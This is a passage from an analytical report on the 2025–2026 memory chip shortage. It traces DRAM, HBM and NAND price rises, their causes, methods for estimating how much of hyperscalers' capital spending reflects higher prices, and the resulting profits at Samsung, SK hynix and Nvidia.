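| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October–December 2025 | +45–50% | 1.5 | |
| January–March 2026 | +93–98% | 2.9 | +55–60% |
| April–June 2026 | +58–63% | 4.6 | +70–75% |
| July–September 2026 | +13–18% | 5.3 | +10–15% |
| October–December 2026 | +10–15% | 6.0 | +15–20% |

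Quarterly price changes compound, so they have to be multiplied. A rise of 45–50% has a midpoint of 47.5%, which multiplies the price by 1.475. The five midpoints give 1.475 × 1.955 × 1.605 × 1.155 × 1.125, or about 6.0 times the starting price. The low ends of the ranges give 5.5 times and the high ends 6.6. Adding the midpoints would give a rise of only 232%, or 3.3 times the starting price. For NAND flash, the four changes in 2026 multiply to about 3.6 times the price in October to December 2025.

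Early in the shortage, TrendForce's forecasts were far too low. It first expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise 8–13% in October to December 2025, then 18–23% (*Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, 2025), and a month later 45–50%. Its first forecast for January to March 2026 was 55–60%. Over the two quarters combined, the first forecasts imply that prices would reach 1.7 times their starting level, while the later figures imply 2.9 times. Older articles that quote the first forecasts can therefore greatly understate the increase.

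Hyperscalers care most about server memory. In August 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put the rise in server DRAM prices at 64% over the second half of 2025 and about 270% over 2026. Together, these rises bring the price to about 6.1 times (1.64 × 3.7) its level in April to June 2025, a quarter earlier than the table's baseline. For the solid-state drives used in data centers, the rises were 35% and 235%, which bring the price to about 4.5 times its level in that same quarter.

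The makers' revenue supports figures of this size. TrendForce's total for the DRAM industry grew from $41.4 billion in July to September 2025 to more than $192.6 billion a year later, about 4.7 times as much, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Counterpoint, another research firm, estimates that the quantity of memory shipped grew only about 4% and the average price reached $1.90 per gigabit, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). If the 4% is also a change over the year, the average price was about 4.5 times its level a year earlier. The table shows 5.3 times for the same quarter, but Counterpoint's average includes HBM.

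HBM became cheaper in the year that ordinary DRAM quadrupled in price, because buyers had agreed HBM prices earlier. Nvidia opened talks for its 2026 supply in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, and early 2026 prices for HBM3E, then the main type, were significantly lower than in 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*.

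The shortage will affect prices in 2027. TrendForce said in August that HBM contract prices could rise by 70–140% in 2027. In November it estimated the 2027 price of the newer HBM4 at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

Hard disks also became more expensive. A compilation written by the AI model Claude and published in Hetzscholdt's *Demand destruction is now measurable* (2026) reports that Seagate has allocated most of its high-capacity drives through 2028 and that Western Digital has built scheduled price increases into its agreements. This fits Jassy's July remark about inflated hard drive prices, but the compilation gives no price per terabyte, so the size of the increase is unclear.

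### A slower rise is still a rise

The quarterly increase in ordinary DRAM prices shrank from nearly 100% at the start of 2026 to 10–15% at the end. Prices were still rising, and the last increase was larger in dollars than the one in autumn 2025. If some quantity of DRAM cost $100 in July to September 2025, the next quarter's 47.5% rise added $47.50. In July to September 2026 the same memory cost about $535, and a 12.5% rise the next quarter added about $67.

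Memory would cost more in 2027 than in 2026 even if prices stopped rising at the end of 2026. The same memory cost about $472 on average over the four quarters of 2026 and about $601 in the fourth. If the price stayed at $601, a company that bought the same amount every quarter would pay 27% more in 2027 than in 2026.

### Where the shortage came from

The shortage stems from the previous glut. Demand for PCs and phones fell after the pandemic, memory prices collapsed, and Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all lost money on memory in 2023. They cut production and postponed investment, so they had less capacity than they might have had when AI demand rose sharply.

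HBM then took up much of that capacity. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E needs about three times as much silicon wafer per bit as DDR5. HBM chips need space for vertical connections, and one faulty chip can spoil a whole stack. Suppose a factory processes 100 wafers, each yielding three units of DDR5 or one unit of HBM. Moving ten wafers to HBM cuts DDR5 output by 10%, from 300 units to 270, and adds ten units of HBM, so total memory output falls by about 7%.

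Demand for ordinary DRAM also grew, so HBM alone does not explain why ordinary DRAM prices rose so much faster. AI agents do much of their work on ordinary processors (CPUs), because they carry out tasks by running software and calling other programs. According to Counterpoint, cloud companies used to install four GPUs for every CPU and now install two, and the ratio is moving toward one to one. CPUs also come with more memory. Each one in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

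By late 2025 the price of server DDR5 had risen so much that makers earned almost as much from a wafer of it as from a wafer of HBM. TrendForce expected DDR5 to become more profitable than HBM in 2026. HBM buyers could no longer count on makers to favor their orders, which helps explain the higher HBM prices for 2027.

The shortage spread to flash memory partly because manufacturers shifted production to DRAM. TrendForce reported that in early 2026 they were converting some NAND flash lines to DRAM because it was more profitable, just as cloud companies were ordering more drives to run AI models. TrendForce expected demand for data center drives, measured in bits, to grow by more than 80% in 2026. Many of these drives also contain a little DRAM, and by July a lack of DRAM was holding back production of some smaller, faster drives.

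Memory makers' inventories were nearly depleted in November 2025, according to TrendForce, and its *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* still puts them at historic lows the following spring. New factories could not add supply in time because building one and bringing it to full production often takes three to five years, by Deloitte's estimate. In the meantime, makers are getting most of their extra output by moving existing lines to newer processes that fit more bits on each wafer.

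A small shortfall can raise memory prices sharply because a hyperscaler will pay almost anything for the last few modules if an expensive server cannot run without them. In March 2026, the research firm Gartner forecast that DRAM prices would rise 125% that year because supply would fall 6.3% short of demand (Pant, 2026, *Forecast*). Gartner expected higher prices to force out other buyers, removing 7% of the demand for memory from phones and PCs.

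Buyers made the shortage worse by stockpiling memory for later use. Cloud companies in the United States accumulated DRAM in April to June 2026 because they could not get enough CPUs to finish their servers. They kept buying because they expected even tighter supply in 2027, according to DRAMeXchange's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026).

### How contract prices reach a hyperscaler

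Quarterly talks over contract prices can run well into the quarter they cover. At the end of October 2025, buyers and makers were still negotiating prices for October to December.

In 2026 large cloud companies moved much of their buying to long-term agreements. Evertiq, citing TrendForce's figures, reports that some agreements signed from April onward include price ceilings, and that by December ceilings covered nearly half of all DRAM purchases by volume. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that some agreements set a price band, which kept certain makers' price increases below the market average.

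The average rise therefore combines very different price changes. Suppose half of all memory has a price ceiling and its price does not change, while the other half starts at the same price and has no ceiling. For the average to rise by 12.5%, the price of the uncapped half must rise by 25%.

A hyperscaler can buy some memory at prices set in long-term agreements and some at current prices. In July to September 2026, American cloud companies that had already signed such agreements ordered additional server modules, and TrendForce named these orders as the main reason contract prices rose that quarter. If a company buys 70 modules at an agreed $1,000 each and another 30 at $1,300, it pays $1,090 on average, so either price alone would misstate its costs.

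Prices also depend on the seller's contracts. I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* reports that Micron's average price rose only about 17% from October to December 2025, the smallest increase among the three large makers, because Micron had negotiated its contracts earlier. Contracts may only delay an increase. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* attributes SK hynix's slower price growth to its long-term contracts, but SK hynix's prices grew the fastest of the three from July to September 2026.

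Smaller buyers often pay more. The chairman of ADATA, a Taiwanese company that builds memory modules, said makers had announced price increases of 20–30% for DRAM and 35–40% for NAND in July to September 2026, according to TrendForce News' *Memory Rally Extends as ADATA Reportedly Sees Q3 DRAM Prices Up 20-30%* (2026). TrendForce's market averages for the same quarter were 13–18% for DRAM and 10–15% for NAND.

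Stockpiles add to the delay. If a hyperscaler bought DRAM between April and June and installed it between October and December, it paid about 23% less than the contract price at installation. For a company that buys finished servers, the delay also depends on when the server maker bought the memory and how soon it raised server prices.

Spot prices are a poor guide to hyperscalers' costs and can even move in the opposite direction to contract prices. According to Hetzscholdt's compilation, the spot price of DDR4, an older memory standard, was 63–70% above the contract price in November 2026 and was drifting down while contract prices rose. Anyone estimating large buyers' costs from spot prices would have put them too high and wrongly concluded that they were falling.

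### Processors, servers and networking

Nvidia reportedly told large customers in August 2026 to expect price increases of more than 15%. That month, TrendForce wrote that memory costs gave suppliers such as Nvidia "greater justification for raising product prices". TrendForce did not say that Nvidia's costs had risen as much as its prices.

In the earlier example, a $30,000 processor contains $4,000 of HBM. A 15% increase in the processor's price adds $4,500, so HBM prices would have to rise by 112.5% to account for all of it. That is within TrendForce's range of 70–140% for 2027, which would add between $2,800 and $5,600. If HBM prices rose by less than 112.5%, some of the increase would cover other costs or add to Nvidia's profit.

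Nvidia's racks also contain a lot of ordinary DRAM. At Counterpoint's average price, the 1.5 terabytes beside each CPU in a Vera Rubin rack would cost about $23,000. Nvidia probably pays less. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia pays "well below" what hyperscalers and the rest of the market pay for DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026).

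If that is right, market prices overstate the rise in Nvidia's costs, and Nvidia can either pass on the saving or keep it. SemiAnalysis adds that Nvidia's low prices pull down the market averages, so the shortage looks milder than it is for other buyers. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, does not get the same terms and generally puts more memory in each processor, so higher memory prices hurt it more. In April SemiAnalysis expected the price of Nvidia's B200 processor to rise by up to 20% by the end of 2026, largely because of memory.

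CPUs were also scarce, which slowed server assembly in the first half of 2026. As supply improved in the second half, companies ordered more memory to go with the new CPUs, and that extra demand can raise memory prices.

Server buyers responded to high prices by choosing less memory. TrendForce found that 32- and 64-gigabyte modules were replacing 96- and 128-gigabyte ones in some systems. If the price per gigabyte doubles and a company halves the memory in each server, it spends the same amount on memory, and the price increase does not show up in its capex. Comparing the prices of whole servers can therefore understate how much component prices have risen.

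Networking equipment contains DRAM too, often of older types that the large makers are abandoning. But Bernstein put switches at about 3% of a data center's cost, so even a 20% rise in their price would add just 0.6% to the total.

### Scarcity or market power

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron took 87% of DRAM revenue in July to September 2026. With so few sellers, high prices could reflect a real shortage, a decision by the makers to supply less than they could, or both.

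TrendForce's wording gives some support to the second explanation. In July it attributed rising consumer DRAM prices partly to "disciplined production cuts" by the leading makers, and in a report listed by GII Research it cited a "profitability-first strategy" alongside AI demand. But most of the cuts came from makers switching production lines from memory for televisions and phones to memory for servers, where customers paid more.

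TrendForce reports historically low stocks and slightly rising production, which suggests the makers are not holding back output overall. If they were, they would have idle production lines or growing stocks. Smaller makers such as Taiwan's Nanya also raised their prices steeply, but they could do so whether their larger rivals were unable to meet demand or chose not to.

Market power more plausibly explains the lack of new factories. Suppose that adding 1% to the world's DRAM supply lowers prices by 5%. If a maker with 38% of the market supplies all the extra memory, it sells 2.6% more, but its revenue falls by 2.5%. A maker with 5% of the market would sell 20% more by supplying the same amount, and its revenue would rise by 14%. A large maker therefore has reason to expand slowly even without an agreement with its rivals. High prices have weakened that restraint, since Deloitte expects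 the three makers' combined capital spending to more than quadruple between 2024 and 2027.

The price rise since 2025 seems to be due mainly to scarcity, made worse by earlier caution about investment. Market concentration probably also helped manufacturers raise prices when supply was short.

Buyers have reason to be suspicious, because the industry has fixed prices before. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) agreed to plead guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002, and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million respectively. A later class action accused Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of jointly restricting supply between 2016 and 2018. The makers argued that they had responded separately to the same market and that the buyers had not shown any agreement between them. In 2022 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case on similar grounds. Under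 US law, makers may each limit output, even if each expects the others to do the same, as long as they do not agree to do so.

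## How to estimate how much of the spending is higher prices

The effect of higher memory prices on a company's capex depends on how much memory it buys, which none of the big four publishes. Outside estimates of the share of 2026 capex that goes to memory chips range from about 30% to just over 50%.

### Estimates of the memory share

On 3 April 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that memory would take about 30% of hyperscalers' capex in 2026, up from about 8% in 2023 and 2024, and a larger share in 2027. The estimate is a share of total hyperscaler spending, which includes ordinary servers and other assets, although the headline of the Tom's Hardware report calls it a share of AI data center spending. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) describes the firm's general method, which is to forecast production factory by factory and compare it with demand for each type of memory.

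TrendForce published a much higher estimate in August. It expects DRAM and NAND flash to take 47% of large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. *The Memory Feedback Loop* (pequityresearch, 2026) cites even higher estimates from J.P. Morgan, at 52% and 73%.

Some estimates that look independent come from the same source. MUFG's *Memory Chip Shortages Ripple Through Markets* (2026) puts memory at about a third of hyperscaler capex, which is SemiAnalysis's 30% rounded up. MUFG expects the five largest American hyperscalers (the big four and Oracle) to spend $775 billion in 2026, so the rounding adds about $26 billion to the estimate of memory spending.

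The gap between 30% and 47% has little to do with which companies each firm covers. TrendForce's capex forecast covers the five American companies plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu of China. The American companies account for nearly 90% of the spending, according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). If memory were 30% of the American companies' capex, it would have to be about 200% of the Chinese companies' capex, which is impossible, to bring the average to 47%.

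The dates matter more, because memory forecasts rose quickly during 2026. In April, Gartner forecast memory revenue of $633 billion for the year. In August, it forecast $837 billion, 32% more. If all of that increase came from prices, $30 of memory in every $100 of capex would become about $40 in every $110, or 36%. Updating SemiAnalysis's estimate this way closes about six of the 17 percentage points.

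SemiAnalysis expected DRAM prices to "more than double" in 2026, while TrendForce expected server DRAM to end the year at 3.7 times its price at the end of 2025. The quarterly changes for server DDR5 in Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) also compound to 3.7 times. SemiAnalysis may have meant the average price over the year, in which case the two assumptions are closer than they look.

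Flash memory could account for much of the rest. TrendForce includes it, but Tom's Hardware mentions only DRAM and HBM when it describes SemiAnalysis's estimate. Business buyers took 43% of NAND revenue in January to March, and Counterpoint expected their share to pass 60% by the end of the year, according to Wccftech's *NAND Revenue Explodes 3.5x to a Record $46 Billion* (2026). If business buyers took half of the $271 billion that TrendForce forecasts for NAND in 2026, they would spend about $135 billion, equal to 15% of the nine companies' capex. But the nine companies buy only part of that, and SemiAnalysis may have counted flash too. Castellano (2026) reports in *SemiAnalysis Is Right About Memory. AI Economics Will Decide the Winners* that the firm's summer estimate for Nvidia systems included it.

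### Testing the shares against memory makers' revenue

Hyperscalers' spending on memory cannot exceed memory makers' total revenue, which also includes sales for phones, PCs, cars and everyone else's servers. Converting an estimate of memory's share of capital spending into dollars and comparing it with that revenue can therefore show that the estimate is too high, but not that it is too low.

TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) forecasts memory revenue of $889 billion in 2026 and $1,283 billion in 2027. Gartner's forecasts are lower, at $837 billion and $1,076 billion. The table applies SemiAnalysis's share to MUFG's capex total for five companies, and TrendForce's shares to TrendForce's totals for nine companies.

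| Estimate | Capex ($ billion) | Implied memory spending ($ billion) | Share of TrendForce's revenue forecast | Share of Gartner's revenue forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemiAnalysis, 30% in 2026 | 775 | 233 | 26% | 28% |
| TrendForce, 47% in 2026 | 887 | 417 | 47% | 50% |
| TrendForce, 68% in 2027 | 1,300 | 884 | 69% | 82% |

SemiAnalysis's estimate passes easily, and TrendForce's estimate for 2026 passes by a smaller margin. MUFG cites a Bloomberg figure that data centers account for about 70% of memory demand in 2026. If they also account for about 70% of memory revenue, the nine companies would be buying about two thirds of all data center memory, leaving about a third for smaller cloud companies, neoclouds and businesses with their own servers.

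DRAM revenue is running above forecast, which makes the test slightly easier to pass. DRAM makers earned about $97 billion in January to March, $155 billion in April to June and $193 billion in July to September. Evertiq reports that TrendForce expects average DRAM prices, including HBM, to rise 15–20% in the fourth quarter. If volumes stay level, DRAM revenue for the year will be about $670 billion, compared with the $619 billion that TrendForce forecast in May. Adding TrendForce's NAND forecast brings total memory revenue to about $940 billion, and $417 billion is 44% of that.

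A second test compares memory with spending on equipment alone. Short-lived assets were at most about three quarters of Microsoft's capex in 2026. At a company with that mix, memory would have to be 63% of equipment spending to reach 47% of capex. But SemiAnalysis expects memory to pass 30% of the cost of Nvidia systems by the end of 2026, according to Castellano. If Nvidia systems are half of the company's equipment spending, memory would have to be about 95% of the other half, which is hardly possible for machines that also contain processors, circuit boards and network cards. If Nvidia systems are only a quarter, memory would still have to be 74% of the rest.

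If memory is 30% of capex, it makes up 40% of equipment spending, and the half of that spending that does not go to Nvidia would be about 50% memory. That 50% is high but believable for ordinary servers and storage at 2026 prices.

TrendForce's 47% could still be right if it includes memory that companies have bought but not yet installed. TrendForce's *Server DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) describes buyers "aggressively accumulating inventory". For memory in machines installed in 2026, a share of 30–40% fits both tests better.

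The 68% forecast for 2027 is harder to believe. It implies that the nine companies' spending on everything except memory will fall from $470 billion to $416 billion, although TrendForce expects the supply of HBM and server DRAM to grow 27% that year. The extra memory will need processors and buildings, and Nvidia is reportedly raising its prices. The forecast also implies that the nine companies will spend $467 billion more on memory than in 2026, while TrendForce's May forecast is for the whole memory market to grow by $393 billion. For both forecasts to be right, other buyers would have to spend about $74 billion less. Some of them may, but the two forecasts come from different months and may be inconsistent.

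### From memory share to price effect

Even a correct estimate of memory's share of spending does not show how much of the spending is due to higher prices, because companies already bought memory before the shortage and have since put more of it in each machine. Nvidia's B300 processor has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 in the older H200, according to Epoch AI.

If memory makes up 8% of a company's spending, then out of every $100 it spends $8 on memory and $92 on everything else. For memory's share to rise to 30% while the $92 stays the same, memory spending has to reach about $39, nearly five times as much. If the company buys the same quantity of memory, the price has risen almost fivefold, and higher prices account for about $31 of the $39. If it buys twice as much, the price has risen about two and a half times, and higher prices account for about $23.

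If M is memory spending and m is the price as a multiple of the baseline price, the same memory would have cost M ÷ m at the baseline price. The price effect is the difference:

price effect = M × (1 − 1/m)

Higher prices account for half of the spending if prices have doubled, and two thirds if they have tripled. The percentage increase applies to what the same memory would have cost at the old prices. If prices have doubled, memory that now costs $57 billion would have cost $28.5 billion, so higher prices account for the other $28.5 billion. A common mistake is to apply the 100% increase to the current $57 billion, which attributes all of the spending to higher prices.

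For Microsoft's April forecast of $190 billion, a 30% share gives memory spending of $57 billion and a 47% share gives about $89 billion.

| Price multiple since the baseline (m) | Price effect at a 30% share | Price effect at a 47% share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | $19 billion | $30 billion |
| 2 | $28.5 billion | $45 billion |
| 3 | $38 billion | $60 billion |
| 4 | $43 billion | $67 billion |

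The price effect grows more slowly as m rises, because it can never exceed the total spent on memory. If memory is 30% of spending, raising m from 3 to 4 adds about $5 billion to the estimate. Raising the memory share from 30% to 47% adds more than $20 billion if prices have tripled. Once prices have risen this far, an error in the memory share changes the estimate more than an error in the price multiple.

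The formula holds the quantity of memory fixed, but Microsoft might have bought more memory at the old prices. In that case, it would have saved less than the price effect.

### Reconciling the formula with Microsoft's $25 billion

If all of Hood's $25 billion is memory, rearranging the formula gives a price multiple of M ÷ (M − 25), which is about 1.8 at a 30% share and 1.4 at a 47% share. Market prices rose much more. Using the midpoints in Evertiq's table, server DDR5 costs about 3.05 times as much on average over 2026 as it did in the last quarter of 2025. The earlier figure of 3.7 is the multiple at the end of the year, so applying it to the whole year's purchases would overstate the effect. At a 30% share, a multiple of 3.05 gives a price effect of $38 billion.

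An undisclosed baseline could explain the difference. Hood's figure for April to June suggests that she measured increases from January to March 2026, when prices had already nearly doubled. Server DDR5 prices over the year average only about 1.56 times that quarter's level, which gives $20 billion at a 30% memory share and $32 billion at 47%. A share of about 37% would give $25 billion. However, this calculation treats all memory like server DDR5 and relies on second-half prices that nobody knew when Hood made her forecast.

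Earlier baselines give much larger estimates of the price effect. MUFG's chart shows DRAM prices up 683% between February 2025 and May 2026, a multiple of 7.8. The increase is probably this large because the chart follows spot prices. At a 30% share, that multiple gives a price effect of $50 billion, twice Microsoft's figure.

Existing contracts could also explain the $25 billion figure. If the market price of memory has tripled but Microsoft still gets 61% of its memory at the old price, it pays about 1.8 times as much on average. Higher prices then account for $25 billion of its spending if memory is 30% of the total. If memory is 47%, Microsoft would need to get about 80% of it at the old price to reach the same figure.

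The mix of memory types has a similar effect, because HBM prices did not rise with the rest of the market. The table Evertiq published shows no change in HBM4 prices in any of the last three quarters of 2026, while LPDDR5X, the low-power DRAM that Nvidia puts beside its CPUs, rose 80–85% in the second quarter alone. If Microsoft's $57 billion consisted of $20 billion of HBM at an unchanged price and $37 billion of other memory at three times the old price, higher prices would account for two thirds of the $37 billion, or $24.7 billion.

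In a case like this, the safest method is to calculate the price effect for each type of memory and add the results. Averaging the multiples, weighted by spending, gives 2.3 and a price effect of $32 billion, which is too high. The correct overall multiple is 1.8, which is the $57 billion divided by the about $32 billion that the same memory would have cost at the old prices.

If processors and hard disks accounted for $5 billion of the $25 billion, higher memory prices would account for the other $20 billion, and the implied multiples would fall to about 1.5 and 1.3.

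These explanations are all plausible and several probably apply at once, so Hood's figure cannot show whether SemiAnalysis or TrendForce is closer to the truth. But a 47% share, a baseline in 2025 and purchases mostly at market prices would together give a price effect of about $60 billion, and Hood's figure makes it unlikely that all three are correct.

### Memory inside bought-in processors

Counting only a hyperscaler's direct purchases of modules and drives leaves out the HBM inside its processors. Suppose a company buys $10 million of DRAM modules and 1,000 processors at $30,000 each, with $4,000 of that price going to HBM. Memory is then $14 million of the $40 million total, or 35%. Counting only the modules gives 25%.

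Adding the processor bill to the memory makers' sales counts the HBM twice, because the $30 million for processors already includes it. Price increases are easy to double-count in the same way. If the price of HBM rises by $2,000 per processor and the seller raises the processor's price by $4,500, the buyer pays $4,500 more, not $6,500, and at most $2,000 of that is due to memory.

Companies also buy HBM in different ways. SemiAnalysis reports that Amazon buys HBM for its own AI processors directly, instead of through the companies that help design them, which lowers its cost. This HBM counts among Amazon's memory purchases, while a company that buys finished processors pays for HBM as part of the processor price. Comparing the two companies' direct memory purchases would make Amazon look more exposed to memory prices than it is.

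It also matters whether a memory share is a share of the cost of making a processor or of its selling price. According to Epoch AI, HBM grew from 52% of component costs at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025 for AI processors designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Somala's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* puts the four designers' HBM spending at roughly $12 billion in 2024 and $32 billion in 2025.

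Buyers paid far more for AI processors than the components cost. The quarterly figures in Epoch AI's study of processor prices add up to about $196 billion of spending in 2025, so the $32 billion of HBM was about 16% of what buyers paid. The true share is slightly higher because the $196 billion includes some Chinese processors that the HBM figure leaves out. Applying the 63% to a hyperscaler's processor bill would still overstate its HBM costs about fourfold.

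Even the 16% leaves out much of the memory in an AI server, because Epoch AI's component costs cover only the AI processor itself, not the accompanying CPUs, storage or networking. The DRAM that serves those CPUs rose in price during 2026, while HBM did not, so counting only AI processors would leave out most of the effect of higher prices on spending that year.

### Official price indexes

Statisticians measure real growth by dividing spending by a price index. If a company's hardware spending rises 50% while the relevant index rises 11%, the company has bought about 35% more hardware (1.50 ÷ 1.11).

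The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes several price indexes that could be used for this estimate, and they show different increases. Its *Import Price Index (End Use)* (2026) for computers, peripherals and semiconductors rose 11% from June to October 2026, from 55.0 to 61.1. The version without semiconductors rose about 10%. Among the Bureau's producer price indexes, which cover goods made in the United States, the one for computer storage devices rose 13% from December 2025 to April 2026, while the one for electronic computers barely changed, going from 100.250 to 100.265.

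The computer index barely changed, even though contract prices for server DDR5 nearly doubled in the first quarter. Capital Economics (2026) found that producer prices for electronic components and accessories rose 10.3% in February alone. American computer makers may have been using up memory they had bought at lower prices, or selling computers at prices already agreed. The index may also include few of the servers that hyperscalers buy, since much of that equipment is imported.

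The import indexes are closer to what hyperscalers buy, but they also cover laptops and other consumer equipment. A hyperscaler that buys mostly servers full of memory could have faced a much larger increase, so the import indexes give only a rough lower estimate of the price effect. Using the flat computer index would treat nearly all of the extra spending as real growth.

The Bureau also tries to remove quality improvements from its indexes, so a server that costs the same but does more work counts as cheaper. The Bureau's *Producer Price Index by Commodity* (2026) for servers and other multi-user computers fell from 353.5 in December 2004 to 100 in February 2023, or nearly 7% a year. Even flat prices are therefore worse for buyers than the trend. A hyperscaler that had planned for server prices to fall 7% but saw them rise 10% spent 18% more than planned (1.10 ÷ 0.93).

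### Gigawatts and computing power

Hyperscalers often report how many gigawatts of capacity they have added. Memory prices do not affect this number, so it is a useful check on spending, but it does not measure the extra computing that newer processors get from the same power.

Dividing a quarter's capex by the gigawatts added that quarter gives a misleading cost per gigawatt. Microsoft added about a gigawatt in January to March 2026 and reported $31.9 billion of capex, but it had paid for much of the construction earlier, and some of the $31.9 billion went to sites that will open later. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. An average over several years is more reliable, though it hides recent price changes.

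Computing power is a more direct measure. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI processors sold each quarter doubles every nine months, or about 2.5-fold growth a year. Since 2023, computing power per dollar has grown about 49% a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 gives about 1.7, so spending on AI processors grew about 70% a year after inflation. Better processors account for the rest of the growth in computing power.

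The 49% is the average annual growth in performance per dollar, which is the combined performance of the processors sold in each quarter divided by what buyers paid for them. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell processors.

This measure has three weaknesses for judging 2026. The data stop at the end of 2025, before most of the increase in memory prices. Epoch AI also uses a single price for most processors the whole time they are on sale, so it would miss an increase like the one SemiAnalysis expected for the B200. The prices cover only the processor or the module that carries it, not the DRAM and flash in the rest of the server.

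Epoch AI also measures performance by the peak figure on each processor's specification sheet. Memory often limits how much of that performance a customer can use. TrendForce (2026) relays a report that Nvidia is reducing the memory in its Vera Rubin racks because of high prices. A rack with less memory has the same peak performance and costs less, so performance per dollar would appear to improve even if the rack did some jobs more slowly.

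So far, useful output seems to have grown faster than peak performance. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. Part of a hyperscaler's gain in useful output therefore appears in neither its capex nor its processors' specifications.

### Dearer memory and cheaper computing

Memory can become more expensive while computing becomes cheaper, because memory is only one part of a system that does more work with each generation. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 2.3 times as much computing power on Nvidia's GB300 as on the older H100. Castellano reports that memory made up 10–15% of the cost of Nvidia systems two years before the shortage reached its 2026 level. If memory made up 12.5% of a system's cost and tripled in price, the system would cost 25% more. The buyer would still get nearly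 1.9 times as much computing power per dollar as with the H100.

A buyer can get more computing per dollar and still spend much more because memory prices rose. Suppose a new system would have cost $100,000 at the old memory prices and now costs $125,000. The price effect is $25,000, or 20% of the bill, however much better the new system is than older ones. Performance per dollar compares the new system with an older one, while the price effect compares two prices for the same system. Neither can therefore be subtracted from the other, and an improvement in performance per dollar doesn't show that higher prices didn't matter.

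Better processors offset higher memory prices only while buyers are moving to a new generation. Between generations, when performance per dollar improves by about 6% a year, a 25% increase in system cost would leave a company with about 15% less computing per dollar.

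## How to trace the money to the chipmakers

Samsung and SK hynix together made about $143 billion in operating profit in July to September 2026, nearly twice what Nvidia made in its latest quarter. Over the year, the two memory makers' quarterly profit rose by about $126 billion and Nvidia's by about $42 billion. Nearly all of the memory makers' increase came from higher prices.

### The suppliers' results

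Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of production, research and administration, before interest and tax. Gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after production costs alone.

The Nvidia figures below come from its results release for the quarter to 25 October. SK hynix's latest figures come from SK hynix (2026), and the earlier ones come from its release for the same quarter of 2025. Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) gives Samsung's latest figures and their growth, from which the year-earlier figures can be calculated.

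| Company | Revenue a year earlier | Latest revenue | Operating profit a year earlier | Latest operating profit | Operating margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | $57.0 billion | $115.8 billion | $36.0 billion | $77.5 billion | 63% to 67% |
| SK hynix | 24.4 trillion won | 104.6 trillion won | 11.4 trillion won | 83.3 trillion won | 47% to 80% |
| Samsung (whole company) | 86.1 trillion won | 195.3 trillion won | 12.2 trillion won | 107.4 trillion won | 14% to 55% |

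At about 1,330 won to the dollar, SK hynix's latest operating profit was about $63 billion and Samsung's about $80 billion.

Samsung also makes phones, televisions and screens, but its chip division earned 106.5 trillion won of the company's 107.4 trillion won quarterly operating profit. The division's operating margin was 72%. 박 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* that memory revenue rose 427% to 140.7 trillion won, which implies about 26.7 trillion a year earlier. Samsung reports profit for the whole chip division, which also makes processors for other companies, so the profit on memory alone could be somewhat higher or lower.

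Samsung both sells and buys memory. Its division that makes phones, televisions and appliances lost 0.8 trillion won in the quarter, and higher memory prices probably contributed. To the extent that they did, the higher prices moved profit from one part of Samsung to another.

Net profit is a poor guide to what SK hynix earns on memory because it also reflects tax, interest, currency movements and changes in the value of investments. The company's net margin fell from 52% to 38% while its operating margin rose from 47% to 80%. Its net profit was 39.8 trillion won, less than half of its operating profit.

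Nvidia's free cash flow was $43.8 billion, up from $22.1 billion a year earlier, according to 元变量's *黄仁勋的印钞机又响了* (2026). That was about $21 billion less than its net profit, partly because Nvidia increased its inventory by about $8 billion to prepare for sales of its new Rubin systems.

SK hynix's cash balance gives a rough idea of its free cash flow. *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026) reports that the company's cash rose by 26.5 trillion won during the quarter and its borrowings fell by 2.8 trillion. The combined improvement of 29.3 trillion won, or about $22 billion, is what remained after spending on factories and any payments to shareholders. Free cash flow does not deduct shareholder payments, so it was probably higher. *SK Hynix postQ* (Ansari and Kyal, 2026) reports that the company's free cash flow in the previous quarter substantially exceeded analysts' forecasts.

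Micron's fiscal quarter ends about four weeks before the Korean makers' quarter, so its results reflect slightly earlier prices. This matters when contract prices are rising by 10% or more a quarter.

### How much of the memory makers' profit is price

To separate price from volume exactly, an analyst needs to know how much memory a company sold and at what average price. For SK hynix, revenue and costs are enough for a good estimate because the price increase was so large.

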